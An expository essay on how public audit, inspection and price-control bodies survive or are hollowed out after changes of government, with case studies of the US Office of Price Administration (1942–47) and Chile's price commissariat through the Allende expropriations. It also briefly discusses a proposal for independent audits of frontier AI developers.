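# Durability of government audit and inspection regimes after a change of political control

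## What it means for an inspection body to survive a change of government

Governments create bodies to check on others, such as inspectorates that visit factories, audit offices that examine the accounts of ministries and councils, and commissions that cap the price of bread. One party or coalition usually supplies the votes for such a body, and eventually it loses power. A change of political control occurs when a party or coalition that did not create the body replaces the one that did, in the executive, the legislature or both. The new government may keep the body, change what it does, deprive it of resources or abolish it.

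*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the US federal government's own list of abolished agencies and found that more than half of the agencies created since 1946 had gone by the end of 1997. American political scientists had long assumed that an agency, once created, lasts more or less for ever. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the theory, also rejects that assumption. Whether a body has "gone" depends on what one counts, which matters a good deal for bodies whose value lies in what their staff do from week to week.

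### Auditors, inspectors and price controllers

An auditor checks an organisation's own account of its finances. For a company, this means comparing the yearly figures with invoices, bank records and warehouse stock, usually by sample, and giving an opinion on whether the figures are fair. Public auditors do the same for a ministry or a town, and often also assess whether the money was well spent. An inspector visits a site, such as a kitchen or a mine, takes measurements, asks for the maintenance log and records what is wrong. In many systems she can also order the owner to fix it. A price controller sets a maximum price, which takes some knowledge of what the goods cost to make, and then has to find out whether sellers keep to it. A price office therefore needs both accountants and inspectors who visit shops.

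An inspection body is any public or publicly supervised organisation with the power to enter premises, examine or demand records, and report what it finds. An audit mandate is a legal duty on an organisation to submit to examination by an independent auditor. The auditor may be a private firm, in which case the state may do no more than impose the duty and maintain an office to supervise auditors.

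In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose extending the practice to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Outside auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as for a cyberattack; behaviour the developer did not intend; theft of the model or of users' data; and emergent social harms, such as addiction. It would cover the whole company, since even an unreleased model can do damage. Auditors would examine the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company makes decisions, and would interview staff, in as much depth as the desired level of assurance required. Because AI systems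 change so often that a finding can mislead within days or weeks, each finding would lapse once its assumptions stopped holding. At the time of the proposal, most outside assessments fell well short of this and relied on public information and public products.

All such checking burdens the examined firm. The firm pays fees or gives up staff time, opens records it would rather keep private, and risks a bad report. Under a price ceiling, it may also earn less. Most of the people who benefit do not know it. Suppose a rule costs each of ten manufacturers $5 million a year and saves each of ten million households $10. The households together gain $100 million, twice what the manufacturers lose. Yet each manufacturer has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any household will give up an afternoon for $10. The imbalance is worse with safety inspection, because nobody can identify the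 people who would have been hurt in the accidents it prevented.

On this reasoning, an inspection body has a better chance of surviving a change of government if it has a constituency, meaning people or firms who gain from it and will defend it. Sometimes the gain is concentrated enough to create a constituency, as when a trade union wants inspectors in its members' workplaces. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to check developers' promises. Investors and insurers are already organised. Audit firms would also have an interest, since they would be selling the audits. But a list of those who benefit doesn't show whether any of them would spend money and call in favours to defend the audit duty if a government attacked it.

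### Law, organisation, function, activity

Early researchers on policy termination asked what exactly had ended. RAND's *Public policy termination* distinguishes ending a government function from ending an organisation. DeLeon's 1978 scheme, which *Does Governmental Termination Exist?* reworks, has four classes: functions, organisations, policies and programmes. A slightly different division is more useful for inspection bodies. The law survives while the statute or order that grants the powers is in force. The organisation survives while there is a body with a name, staff and a budget. The function survives while somebody has the job, under whatever name. The activity survives while inspectors still visit and auditors still report.

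An agency and its functions can each survive without the other. Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but set up a new Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. In the same year, the Bureau of Mines lost its personnel and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being an independent agency, but most of its people and tasks moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis, who describes all three cases, counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it whole along with its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. He did not count a mere change of name or the transfer of an intact agency into a larger one.

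In the opposite case, which is harder to see, an inspection body survives in law but does little of its work. A hypothetical Lift Safety Office has sixty inspectors and the legal power to enter any building, and it tests nine thousand lifts in a normal year. A new government dislikes the office but leaves the law alone. It does not replace the director when she retires, it freezes hiring, and it cuts the travel budget until nobody can leave the capital. Four years later, eight people remain. They answer letters, update the website and publish an annual report, but they test only seventy lifts a year, each after an accident. The law is still in force, the office keeps its name and premises, and no other body has taken over the job.

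This is hollowing out, which means leaving a body's law in force while removing its staff, money, leadership or activity. Under Lewis's definition, the Lift Safety Office would count as surviving. That definition is reasonable for a study that set out to count terminations, but a list of surviving agencies can't show whether inspection has survived.

In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) define the term as an American president's systematic undermining of an agency's ability to carry out its statutory duties. They think scholars had overlooked it because critics so often portray agencies as all-powerful. In February 2025 they returned to the subject in *President Trump’s Campaign of ‘Structural Deregulation’*, recalling that the tactics they had identified included budget and personnel moves.

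Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that a president's power over policy consists of control, which is the ability to set an agency's agenda and direct its people, and capacity, which is a well-managed staff with expertise and experience. This distinction helps explain why the damage to an inspection body can last. A government needs only control to stop inspection visits, but a later government also needs capacity to restart them, and by then the inspectors who knew the lifts have taken other jobs.

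### Routes to an end

Formal abolition means ending a body by repealing its law, letting that law expire, or revoking the order that created it. Repeal is the most difficult. Opponents have to assemble a majority, in the United States usually in two chambers and with the president's signature, and each member's vote is public. Expiry is much easier for them if the founding law contains a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents then need only prevent a vote, while defenders must find a majority. A body that rests on an executive order is the least protected, because the next president can revoke the order alone. Lewis gives a second reason, besides the need for legislation, to expect agencies with a statute behind them to be harder to abolish: they are better placed to cultivate allies on the committees that write their law and approve their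 funding.

A government can also weaken an inspection body without changing the law, by depriving it of money or staff. The legislature can vote a smaller budget, or none. The executive can try to withhold money that the legislature has already voted, a practice known as impoundment. It can also leave posts vacant, and on a board that needs a quorum, a few vacancies can stop every formal decision even if the staff remain. Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan both tried to weaken agencies in these ways. A slow loss of staff is largely hidden and gives a court little to review, whereas a repeal is public and the next majority can reverse it with another vote.

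A merger can continue an inspection body's work while ending its separate identity. Lewis records in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) that the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost their separate identities in 1999, when the government folded their functions into the State Department. A merger may be a genuine attempt to save money. It may also put inspectors under a minister whose main business is to promote the industry they inspect, and the two can look alike from outside for years. Narrowing a body's scope is even harder to notice. The legislature exempts small firms, raises the threshold at which the duty applies, or removes the right to enter without notice, and the body stays busy with its remaining work.

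The last route is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal rule that sets a floor lets stricter state rules stand, so the state's inspectors keep their work. A federal rule that sets a ceiling bars stricter state rules and can leave a state body with staff and money but nothing to enforce, even though nobody in the state has changed their mind about the rules.

Opponents use these routes when they get the chance, often after a long wait. Lewis argues that agencies remain subject to the politics that created them, and that those who failed to prevent an agency's creation try to destroy it once they hold power. Even an office that mainly produces information can make enemies. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and Southern conservatives with the racial overtones of a community survey in Mississippi. The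 conservative Farm Bureau Federation had opposed it throughout. When the Eisenhower administration came in, the new Secretary of Agriculture terminated the bureau and moved its functions to two other services.

Poor performance is not a neutral test either. Congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951 found outside influence on the loans of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and both parties agreed that something was wrong. Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise the corporation under a single administrator and require that every loan be in the public interest, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

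### Insulation and what it costs

The founders of an inspection body can foresee that a later government may turn against it. Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, built a theory of agency design on that foresight in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) and several later essays. de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes Moe's central idea that a group that wins public authority can impose whatever structure it likes, "but it does not own what it creates". The group's successors have every legal right to undo that structure, so the group uses its time in power to protect the body from them.

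Insulation means design features that make a body harder for the government of the day to control, such as fixed terms, limits on removal and funding outside the annual budget. In Moe's list of such features, an agency's founders write detailed legislation that fixes what it must do and how it must decide. They staff it with professionals, who tend to guard their autonomy, and limit the number of political appointees. They also resist provisions for political oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of the government, and give the courts a larger role in its decisions.

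Insulating an inspection body from its founders' political opponents also makes it harder for the founders themselves to control. Moe thinks they end up with structures they would never choose on technical grounds. The protection also depends on the constitution. In the American system, so many actors can block a new law that a statute, including any insulation written into it, is hard to undo once passed. In a parliamentary system, one majority controls both the government and the legislature, so the next majority can repeal the insulation. Moe and Caldwell concluded that founders in parliamentary systems cannot rely on it.

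Opponents of a new agency usually have enough votes to demand concessions when it is founded, and they use them to make it weaker. Wikisum's *Moe*, an unsigned set of student notes on the 1989 essay, lists their aims with page references. They want structures that hinder effective performance, give politicians access to the agency and a say over its appointments, and let the regulated side present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Moe's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace inspectorate. Organised labour, unsure of the future, wrote in awkward devices to force the agency to act, and business obtained a fragmented set of arrangements in return for its consent. Presidents then add structures of their own, because they want agencies they can direct. Moe expects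 the choices made at the founding to outlast most of the later ones.

Some features serve both sides of this bargain. A larger role for the courts shields an agency from ministers, but it also gives regulated firms somewhere to appeal and a way to delay. One often cannot tell from a statute's text alone which side asked for a clause. Most protections also preserve the law and the organisation better than the inspections themselves. For example, a statute can require every lift to be tested yearly, but the testing still depends on someone hiring inspectors.

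Moe's account has met several objections. Gersen points out that legislators who design agencies may have aims besides protection against a future legislature, such as claiming credit, avoiding blame or bringing benefits home to constituents. Lewis notes that the insulation may not make much difference if governments terminate agencies easily and often.

De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats political uncertainty as a constant when it varies a great deal. In his model, two groups compete repeatedly for power, and the one in office can either respect the other's programmes or wreck them. If the gains from restraint are large enough, both hold back. They do so under a wider range of conditions when elections are less predictable, because a party that expects to spend half its time in opposition has more to fear from retaliation than one that is sure of winning. When the groups can also insulate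 their programmes and one is the clear favourite, only the weaker group does so. As elections become more open, the outcome tends towards both groups insulating or neither. He illustrates the model with the history of American radio regulation and of the tariff, but neither example tests it.

Still, the result for the weaker side makes it harder to judge protections by comparing how long inspection bodies last. If founders give the most protection to the bodies they expect to lose control of, those bodies are also the most likely to face a hostile government, so an early end does not prove that the protection was useless.

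## The US Office of Price Administration, 1942 to 1947

The US Office of Price Administration (OPA) had enormous powers but almost no protection from the politicians who had granted them. President Roosevelt created its forerunner by executive order in April 1941, a year in which consumer prices rose by 10 per cent. Congress gave the agency a statutory basis in the Emergency Price Control Act of January 30, 1942. According to the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, the controls eventually covered almost all civilian goods and services. The act was originally set to expire on June 30, 1943.

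### Ceilings and the people who checked them

The agency published an annotated text of its own law, *Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 and Stabilization Act of 1942* (Office of Price Administration 1944). The law allowed a Price Administrator to set a maximum price for any commodity whose price had risen, or threatened to rise, too far. He had to start, where practicable, from the prices of October 1 to 15, 1941 and adjust for later changes in costs and profits. Ceilings on farm goods could not go below a legal minimum, and the Secretary of Agriculture had to approve any action on those goods. In districts where war work was pushing up rents, the Administrator first recommended a level to the state and local authorities. If they had not achieved it within sixty days, he could impose a ceiling himself.

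The agency could order any dealer to keep records, and it could copy those records, inspect his stock and summon him to testify. From 1944 it could also spend money on goods to use as evidence. A wilful violation carried a fine of up to $5,000 and up to a year in prison. An overcharged customer could sue for as much as three times the overcharge, and if she did not sue within thirty days, the agency could. A seller who broke the rules again after a written warning could lose his licence to trade for up to a year. Only a special Emergency Court of Appeals, and the Supreme Court above it, could strike down a price regulation, so a seller could not ask a sympathetic local judge to suspend one. The agency had no comparable protection from Congress, which could end the whole act early by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature.

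Volunteers did much of the day-to-day enforcement. MR Online, a socialist magazine, describes tens of thousands of them visiting shops to check prices, and tens of thousands more sitting on local price boards that could investigate and fine retailers. Michigan Public (2022) gives a total in the hundreds of thousands, but that also counts paid employees and people at related agencies. Volunteers cost little and know the local shops, but they can quit if they stop believing in the price ceilings.

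### Renewal as a bargain

Congress first extended the act in October 1942, months before it was due to expire. The next extension came on June 30, 1944, the day the law was due to expire, and the notes in Justia's *Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* list another amending act on June 30, 1945. The 1944 extension included concessions to regulated businesses. The Administrator now had to consider the recommendations of the industries he regulated, sellers could protest against a regulation at any time instead of mainly within its first sixty days, and a seller who had overcharged by honest mistake owed less. In 1943, Congress had already barred the agency from requiring grade labels, which made it easier to sell worse goods at the same ceiling price. Duryea's *Crumbs of Judicial Relief* quotes Congress in November 1943 calling the agency's regulations "illegal, absurd, useless, and conflicting".

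Several of these changes were fair to small traders. They are also the kind of concession that Moe expects opponents to extract when an agency is founded. The sunset clause let the OPA's opponents seek such concessions again every year or so.

Congress voted to weaken price control much further in 1946. President Truman had asked for an early extension in September 1945, nine months before the law was due to expire, and repeated the request four times in 1946. The bill spent four and a half months in Congress and reached him on the eve of expiry. Democrats held both houses, but the most damaging amendments came from Republicans. The main one, by Senator Robert Taft of Ohio, required price ceilings high enough to cover manufacturers' current costs plus the profit per unit of sales they had made in 1941. Related clauses added generous markups for wholesalers and retailers.

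In his veto message of June 29 (Truman Library, 1946), Truman said Congress was offering a choice between "inflation with a statute and inflation without one". He objected that 1941 had been an exceptional year, with profit margins half again as large as in 1929. He estimated that a cheap car would cost $225 to $250 more, and household appliances 25 to 30 per cent more, before any knock-on increases. His objection about enforcement was less obvious and probably more important. The agency had issued many uniform ceilings in dollars and cents, which a volunteer could check by comparing a price tag with a list. Under Taft's formula, each manufacturer's ceiling would start from the price he had charged in a fortnight of October 1941, so officials would have to establish what one firm had charged five years earlier before they could prove a violation. Truman predicted that staff would leave as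 the work became futile and that the agency would collapse.

Truman was predicting that amendments would leave price control in place but make it ineffective. He was arguing for his own side and his price estimates were preliminary, but his point about enforcement doesn't depend on those estimates.

Because the act was about to expire, a veto would leave no law in place. Had the act been permanent, a veto would have kept the old, stronger law in force, and Taft's supporters would have needed two-thirds of each house to override it. The expiry date therefore helped opponents of control, as it would help opponents of any expiring law, including an AI audit law. The deadline also made it harder to tell from the votes who supported control. Truman complained that members who wanted effective control had voted for weakening amendments as the best they could get, alongside members who wanted to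 end control altogether. Time reported that his own leaders in Congress thought the bill a dud, but the best one available. Truman vetoed it anyway, and the ceilings lapsed at the end of June.

### Twenty-five days without ceilings

The OPA stayed open on July 1 but could no longer control prices. An executive order, *Providing for the Interim Administration of Certain Continuing Functions* (Truman Library), kept its remaining functions going. It still had its rationing powers, which came from another statute, the Second War Powers Act, and it could still pursue offences that sellers had committed before the expiry.

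The Bureau of Labor Statistics index of 28 basic commodities rose 13.1 per cent in the three years and 42 days up to June 28, 1946, just before the lapse, and 24.8 per cent in the next 26 days. Truman gave both figures in his message to Congress of July 25, also in the Truman Library, and attributed only about two points of the jump to the end of subsidies. The index measured prices in primary markets, before wholesale, and most retailers were still selling old stock at the old prices. The jump also overstates the inflation that the controls had been preventing, because part of it reflected illegal prices that some buyers had already been paying.

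The July 25 law, *Extending the effective period of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* (U.S. Congress 1946), was better for the agency than the bill Truman had vetoed. It moved the base year for manufacturers from 1941 to 1940. It also based ceilings on an industry's average price, so the agency could keep them uniform. In the simplest case, if a product had sold for $100 on average in 1940 and now cost $30 more to make, its ceiling had to average at least $130.

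The new law also weakened price control. It took effect retroactively from June 30, but nobody could be punished for a sale made during the lapse in controls. Livestock and meat stayed free of control until August 20. A new three-member Price Decontrol Board would then decide whether controls on them should return, and no court or department could review its orders. The Secretary of Agriculture now had to certify each month which farm goods were in short supply, and goods he left off the list could not have a price ceiling. Above all, the law required general price control to end by June 30, 1947, and abolished the OPA on that date.

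Truman had already approved the same timetable in his veto message, including the rule that any control needed after June 1947 should go to an agency other than the OPA. By the summer of 1946, more than three months before the midterm election, the president and Congress agreed that the OPA would last at most another year.

### Cattle

Because livestock was free of price controls but likely to come under them again, owners sold quickly, sending cattle to slaughter before fattening them. On August 20 the Decontrol Board restored the ceilings on meat. Within weeks there was very little meat to buy.

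Truman gave two explanations for the meat shortage. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he said that the summer slaughter had used up animals that would normally have come to market in September and October, at heavier weights. He said it was "wholly wrong" to blame price control, a phrase that Time's *The Politics of Meat* quoted. But in a radio broadcast on October 14, available in full from the Truman Library, he spoke of millions of cattle and hogs on ranges, farms and feed lots, and accused sellers of holding goods back because they expected controls to end soon. Many candidates for Congress had pledged to vote to end them. Both explanations can be true, since some animals had been slaughtered too early and owners were holding others back. The second concedes more to Truman's critics, because it means that the price ceilings were keeping meat off the market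 once people expected them to end.

The price control act did not require anyone to sell anything, and farmers did not need a licence that the agency could threaten to take away. In an address on October 14, Truman said he had considered and rejected several remedies. Suspending controls again would lead to another glut and then another shortage, while raising the price ceiling would only encourage owners to wait for a further increase. Seizing the packing houses would be useless without animals to slaughter, and seizing cattle across the whole country was impracticable. Other countries had little meat to spare. He lifted the controls on livestock and meat the next day.

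Sellers of other goods concluded that they too might win decontrol by waiting, as ranchers had. Each time another product was decontrolled, the remaining sellers had more reason to hold back their goods. By late October, according to a decontrol list from the Office of Price Administration, nearly all foods were free of price controls except sugar, syrups, rice, and fats and oils. Controls on fats and oils ended on October 29.

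### Whether the controls deserved to survive

Opponents of price control had a serious case. In his 1946 article *Meat and the Speed of Decontrol*, Hazlitt blamed price control for the meat shortage and noted that meat in storage on October 1 was at its lowest in thirty years. In his account, prices soared when the controls came off, then began to fall within days. Evasion had begun well before the shortage. The National Park Service (2023) cites the agency's own 1944 estimate that as much as 17 per cent of the meat trade went through the black market. It also reports that Ray Sprigle, a Pittsburgh reporter, posed as a black-market buyer in 1945 and bought over 2,000 pounds of meat in three weeks; he also got 10,000 ration stamps for $60. The Independent Institute makes a similar argument to Hazlitt's and cites Hugh Rockoff, an economic historian of price controls, on how sellers evaded the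 rules. Congress had also justified the act by the needs of "the present war", which by the autumn of 1946 had been over for more than a year.

The defenders could point to the record before the lapse. Elrod, in *Full Employment without Inflation*, calculates that the price of the basket of goods the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked for low- and moderate-income families rose only 12 per cent between May 1942 and January 1946, or about 3.3 per cent a year, during an enormous wartime boom. The true figure must be somewhat higher if official prices missed the black market and the decline in quality. Truman also argued that each control should end once supply had caught up with demand, and he thought factories were closing the gap quickly.

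The July figures support the defenders' claim that ceilings were still holding prices down in June 1946, but they don't show whether another year of ceilings would have been worth the shortages. By October the remaining controls had the drawbacks of price control with fewer of its benefits, because sellers expected them to end and behaved accordingly. Truman acknowledged this in his statement of November 9 (Truman Library), blaming an unworkable law but accepting that price control had lost the popular support it needed to work.

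### What the election changed

On November 5, 1946, the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Four days later Truman ended all wage controls and all price controls except those on sugar, rice and rents. The new majority did not take its seats until January, so it could not have ended the controls itself.

According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, November 8, 1946* (1946), John Steelman, who was in charge of the return to a peacetime economy, reported that his group had unanimously decided that only rents should stay under control. The Treasury Secretary, John Snyder, said people believed that Congress would end price controls, and that business was stalled waiting for it to do so. He thought that keeping the controls would lose three to five months of production. Steelman added that his advisory board agreed, and he named Murray and Green, the leaders of the two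 big union federations. Truman wanted this done carefully and "not on basis of election results of November 5th".

The order of events mostly supports the president's account, though he had an obvious motive for giving it after an election defeat. The July law had already set general price control to end in June 1947, and meat and nearly all other foods were free of controls before the election. At most, the result ended the remaining controls less than eight months early. *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), an editorial written three days after the announcement in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said the decision might well have been the same had the elections gone the other way, and traced the decay of price control back to the end of the war or earlier.

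The prospect of the election probably weakened the price ceilings more than its result did. Sellers who expected the next Congress to abolish the ceilings had a reason to hold back goods in September, which made the ceilings harder to defend in October. A change of political control can therefore weaken an inspection body before it happens, if the people under inspection are able to wait for it.

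The meat shortage may in turn have affected votes. The Spectator's *The Truman Tragedy* (1946) predicted in mid-October that lifting the meat controls would not help Truman at the polls, because Republicans could blame the shortage on his intention to bring the controls back. BackStory's *Where’s the Beef?*, a history programme with the historian Meg Jacobs, suggests that the agency may have influenced a presidential election. Empty butchers' shops may well have cost the Democrats votes in 1946, but neither source measures how many, and that year also had strikes and a housing shortage.

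### Why rent control outlived the agency

Truman kept rent control because housing was desperately short and would remain so for a long time, and because tenants could not hold out against a landlord's demands as shoppers could against a grocer's. He did not mention that withholding supply, which had broken the meat controls, was much less effective against rent ceilings. A rancher who keeps a steer for another month can still sell it, perhaps at a heavier weight, but a landlord who keeps a flat empty for a month loses that month's rent for good. Rent ceilings were also easier to enforce, since a flat stays where it is and the tenant knows exactly what she paid last month.

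The July law had also prepared for rent control to move out of the OPA. It required the president to report by April 1, 1947 on goods still in critically short supply, expressly including housing, and to recommend an established department or agency to take over control of them. The same law barred states and cities from controlling the rent of a home while a federal ceiling applied to it, so letting the federal ceilings lapse would have left many tenants with no protection until their state acted.

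On December 12, 1946, Truman merged the OPA and three other wartime bodies into a new Office of Temporary Controls. He told a press conference that day that rent control and sugar rationing were the main OPA programmes that continued by law (transcript, Truman Library). EBSCO's *Office of Price Administration* dates the agency's formal abolition to May 29, 1947, but it had stopped being a separate agency in the December merger. The new Republican Congress declared in an appropriation act of March 22, 1947 (cited in a presidential order in the Library of Congress) that the Office of Temporary Controls should close by June 30. Rent control moved again, to the Housing Expediter, an official whose main task had been to get homes built for veterans. In the Housing and Rent Act of 1947, Congress then kept ceilings on most existing rented homes, but on looser terms.

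## Chile's price commissariat and its successors, 1932 to 1990

Chile's whole system of price control survived by moving to another office, as American rent control did after the Office of Price Administration. A government that lasted little more than three months set up the system in August 1932. Later presidents who had no sympathy with that government kept it, renamed it and added to its powers. In 1970, Salvador Allende began using those powers to take over textile mills. Chile's present consumer protection service descends from the same organisation but cannot fix prices.

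### A decree from a short-lived government

The Depression hit Chile hard because its economy depended on exports of raw materials. Abarca (2023), in *Libre Competencia antes de la Libre Competencia*, writes that prices rose generally in 1931 and 1932 and that workers' wages did not keep up. Governments had already tried to control food prices through the town councils, but these had too few inspectors. In May 1932 Congress created a ten-member price commission, but a coup removed the president within weeks and the commission never applied its law.

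The junta that took power on June 4, 1932 called its regime the Socialist Republic. After twelve days Carlos Dávila, a junta member and former ambassador to Washington, exiled his more radical colleagues and made himself provisional president. He ruled without Congress, by decree laws that had the force of statutes. On August 30 he signed Decree Law 520, which created the Comisariato General de Subsistencias y Precios, a commissariat for basic supplies and prices. Two weeks later he resigned under pressure from the army.

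The commissariat could fix the price of food, clothing, fuel, lighting, transport and medicines, after allowing for production costs and a legitimate profit. It could also fine sellers, requisition hoarded goods and restrict exports. To avoid the failures of the town councils, the drafters gave it full-time specialists, its own provincial offices and 300,000 pesos for its first year. It also kept the fines it collected, a rule opponents singled out for criticism because it gave the inspectors a financial interest in finding offences.

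The most far-reaching articles concerned ownership. Article 4 declared farms, factories and shops that dealt in essential goods to be of public utility, which made it legally possible to expropriate them, but only to meet the people's urgent needs. Article 5 allowed the president to expropriate a business that stayed idle. Article 6 allowed him to order a producer to make essential goods in set quantities and qualities, and to expropriate the firm if the owner disobeyed.

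Juan Bautista Rossetti, the labour minister who drafted the decree, told the newspaper La Nación that the decree had buried the old liberal state and secured the socialist era. In a letter, he also told the Archbishop of Santiago, whose church owned much land, that the commissariat would violate no legitimate right.

### Kept open, mostly idle

In October 1932 an acting president dismissed the commissioner, on the ground that the decree dealt with temporary conditions that no longer existed. He appointed another commissioner instead of closing the office, and Arturo Alessandri, who won the presidential election that month, confirmed the appointment.

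Alessandri's government favored exports and low public spending, and its plans did not include price control. Yet in May 1933 he told Congress that a body to prevent abusive prices was indispensable while living costs were rising and people were out of work. But in August 1933 the commissioner declared a last batch of goods essential, mostly industrial supplies such as sulphur and insecticides, and for the next five years the office only fixed occasional prices. La Opinión, a Santiago newspaper, reported in 1947 that Alessandri had kept the office merely to give some small posts to poor members of the Democratic Party.

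President Alessandri had inherited the commissariat and hollowed it out, though he found some use for its payroll. Rossetti complained in 1933 that the law was sound but the authorities did not apply it, and Socialists and Communists made the same complaint for years. Food prices were rising, so closing the office would have given them an easy grievance, while leaving it idle did Alessandri little harm.

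It also left his opponents an office they could restart without a new law. The Popular Front, a coalition of centre and left parties, came to power at the end of 1938. In August 1939 a new commissioner ordered all traders to declare their stocks under oath, and retailers to display prices on official notices. The next month, a long list of foods was added to the essential goods. Poor customers bought tea loose, a pinch at a time, and paid up to 200 pesos a kilo when it cost 36 wholesale. The commissariat invited tenders for a cheap packaged tea, and the winning firm sold it at 40 pesos a kilo.

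President Aguirre Cerda claimed that the commissariat's decrees had cut prices by 15 to 25 per cent on average, but the prices of meat, sugar, potatoes and tea went on rising. A law of December 1943 added local boards with members from unions and other associations, who could visit shops to check prices and weights, much as American volunteers did at the time. Business organisations fought the commissariat throughout. Its most persistent critic was Jorge Alessandri, Arturo's son, who led the Santiago Chamber of Commerce and disputed its legal basis.

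### New names and wider powers

In 1953 President Carlos Ibáñez replaced the commissariat with the Superintendencia de Abastecimientos y Precios (superintendency of supplies and prices). Guerrero Becar (2020) finds in *Funciones y atribuciones del Servicio Nacional del Consumidor* that the new body kept the original powers and gained an express power to investigate offences and impose fines. The superintendency had no special protection from the government of the day. A legal text from the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional, Chile's Library of Congress, lists it among the services attached to the Ministry of Economy, next to the national statistics office and the state purchasing department.

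Jorge Alessandri, who had earlier fought the commissariat's powers, became president in 1958. In 1960 he replaced the superintendency with the Dirección de Industria y Comercio (DIRINCO), a directorate of industry and commerce, but kept those powers. They were easy to miss in the 1960 decree because it did not list them all. Guerrero Becar points out that one clause gave DIRINCO's director whatever powers the superintendent had held, and those went back to the 1932 decree. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation that draws on the consumer service's own 2005 history, describes DIRINCO's daily work as receiving consumer complaints, checking them and punishing offenders.

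As Gomién (1978) stresses in *Expropiacion en la industria, segun decreto ley 520*, none of these changes weakened the power to expropriate. Congress widened it in 1966, under President Eduardo Frei, with a law that limited price rises for the year and declared every item in the consumer price index an essential good. The law also extended expropriation to producers and wholesalers who caused shortages by cutting output without good reason, hiding stocks or speculating.

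Frei's government wanted to hold prices down. But the state could expropriate firms that dealt in essential goods, so each item that officials added to the list of those goods to control its price exposed more firms to a takeover. Over thirty years, the list had grown to include sewing machines, hats and donkeys.

### Allende's use of the decree

Allende took office on November 3, 1970. He wanted to bring much of industry into state ownership, but his coalition did not have a majority in Congress. The coalition's representatives argued that Chile's legal order was flexible enough to be transformed by its own means. Decree Law 520 suited this approach because it let the president expropriate by decree, without a vote in Congress. DIRINCO first had to request the expropriation, and the Council for the Defence of the State, the government's lawyers, had to give a favourable report.

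The council reported on the Bellavista Tomé textile mill on November 30, less than four weeks after the inauguration. The mill had stopped work. In the council's view, the state could take all the assets that served the mill, including machinery already removed, and leave the debts with the company. Creditors would have to claim against the compensation.

In 1971 the Comptroller General, who reviews the legality of government acts, ruled that the expropriated plants were not separate legal entities and were part of DIRINCO's capital. DIRINCO, a price inspectorate, therefore owned and ran textile mills while it policed the prices of other manufacturers. Oddly for a socialist government, the ruling also meant that the mill workers, as employees of a state service, could not form a union or strike.

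Decree Law 520 was only one of several ways the government took control of firms. That November, it used a 1945 labour law to put two US-controlled companies under state administration, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Control taken of U.S. firms*. *Chile*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, mentions takeovers in brewing, coal, fishing and poultry, and of about ninety smaller enterprises. It gives as grounds that owners were abandoning the firms or that bankruptcy threatened supplies.

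### The legal dispute

The Lanera Austral mill near Punta Arenas made synthetic fibre without interruption until January 14, 1971. At five the next morning, twelve of its twenty salaried employees and two of its seventy-one manual workers occupied it, and production stopped. In February the government moved to expropriate the mill as an idle business. The Comptroller sent inspectors, who established these facts, and he refused to register the expropriation decree. He held that an occupied factory was not legally idle, however long the occupation lasted.

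Allende overrode the Comptroller with a decree of insistence. If every minister signs such a decree, the Comptroller must register the measure even if he considers it illegal. According to *Chile*, Allende's critics thought he was abusing a power meant for civil war, invasion or natural disaster.

Gomién accuses the government of misuse of power, the administrative-law term for using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Article 4 allowed expropriation only to meet urgent needs, but she argues that the government wanted to socialise production. Her case is strongest on Lanera Austral, because if an occupation counts as idleness, fourteen people can make a working factory liable to expropriation. It is weaker on Bellavista Tomé, which had stopped production, and Gomién accepts that even a partial stoppage could be enough. Rossetti's talk of a socialist era also suggests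 that Allende's aims were closer to those of the decree's founders than to those of the presidents who later kept it.

Opponents called this use of old laws *resquicios legales*, or legal loopholes. The jurist Eduardo Novoa traced the phrase to the crude political confrontation of those years, in a passage quoted in Polanco Ramírez's *El pensamiento jurídico-social de Eduardo Novoa Monreal*. Díaz Nieva's *En torno a la erosión del estado de Derecho* (2014) sides with the critics, arguing that Allende's first measures opened the way to the erosion of the rule of law. Yet the expropriation articles were in force, and successive governments had re-enacted or extended them. A president who relied on them for a plant that had truly closed was using the law much as it was written.

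Both houses of Congress tried to take the power back by passing a measure that required their approval for expropriations. Allende vetoed it and, as *Chile* recounts, insisted that only a two-thirds vote could override him. Before 1970, a simple majority and a willing president could have repealed the 1932 articles. Once a president depended on them, his opponents needed a two-thirds majority, if his reading of the constitution was right.

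The owners had more success over compensation. The constitution had once required the state to pay for property before taking possession, so officials who wanted a factory had to ask a court to value it and then pay. A later constitutional text dropped that condition, and DIRINCO could take possession as soon as the president ordered the expropriation. The procedure in the decree stayed the same, and it allowed only the state to ask for the valuation. An owner who had lost his factory could not use the decree to force the state to fix his compensation, and the state had no reason to hurry.

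On May 25, 1973, the Supreme Court accepted this objection. It held that the constitution required an expropriation law to contain specific rules on compensation, that Article 7 of the old decree had none, and that the article could not apply in the case before it. The ruling came two and a half years after the first expropriations and less than four months before the armed forces overthrew Allende.

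### From price control to consumer advice

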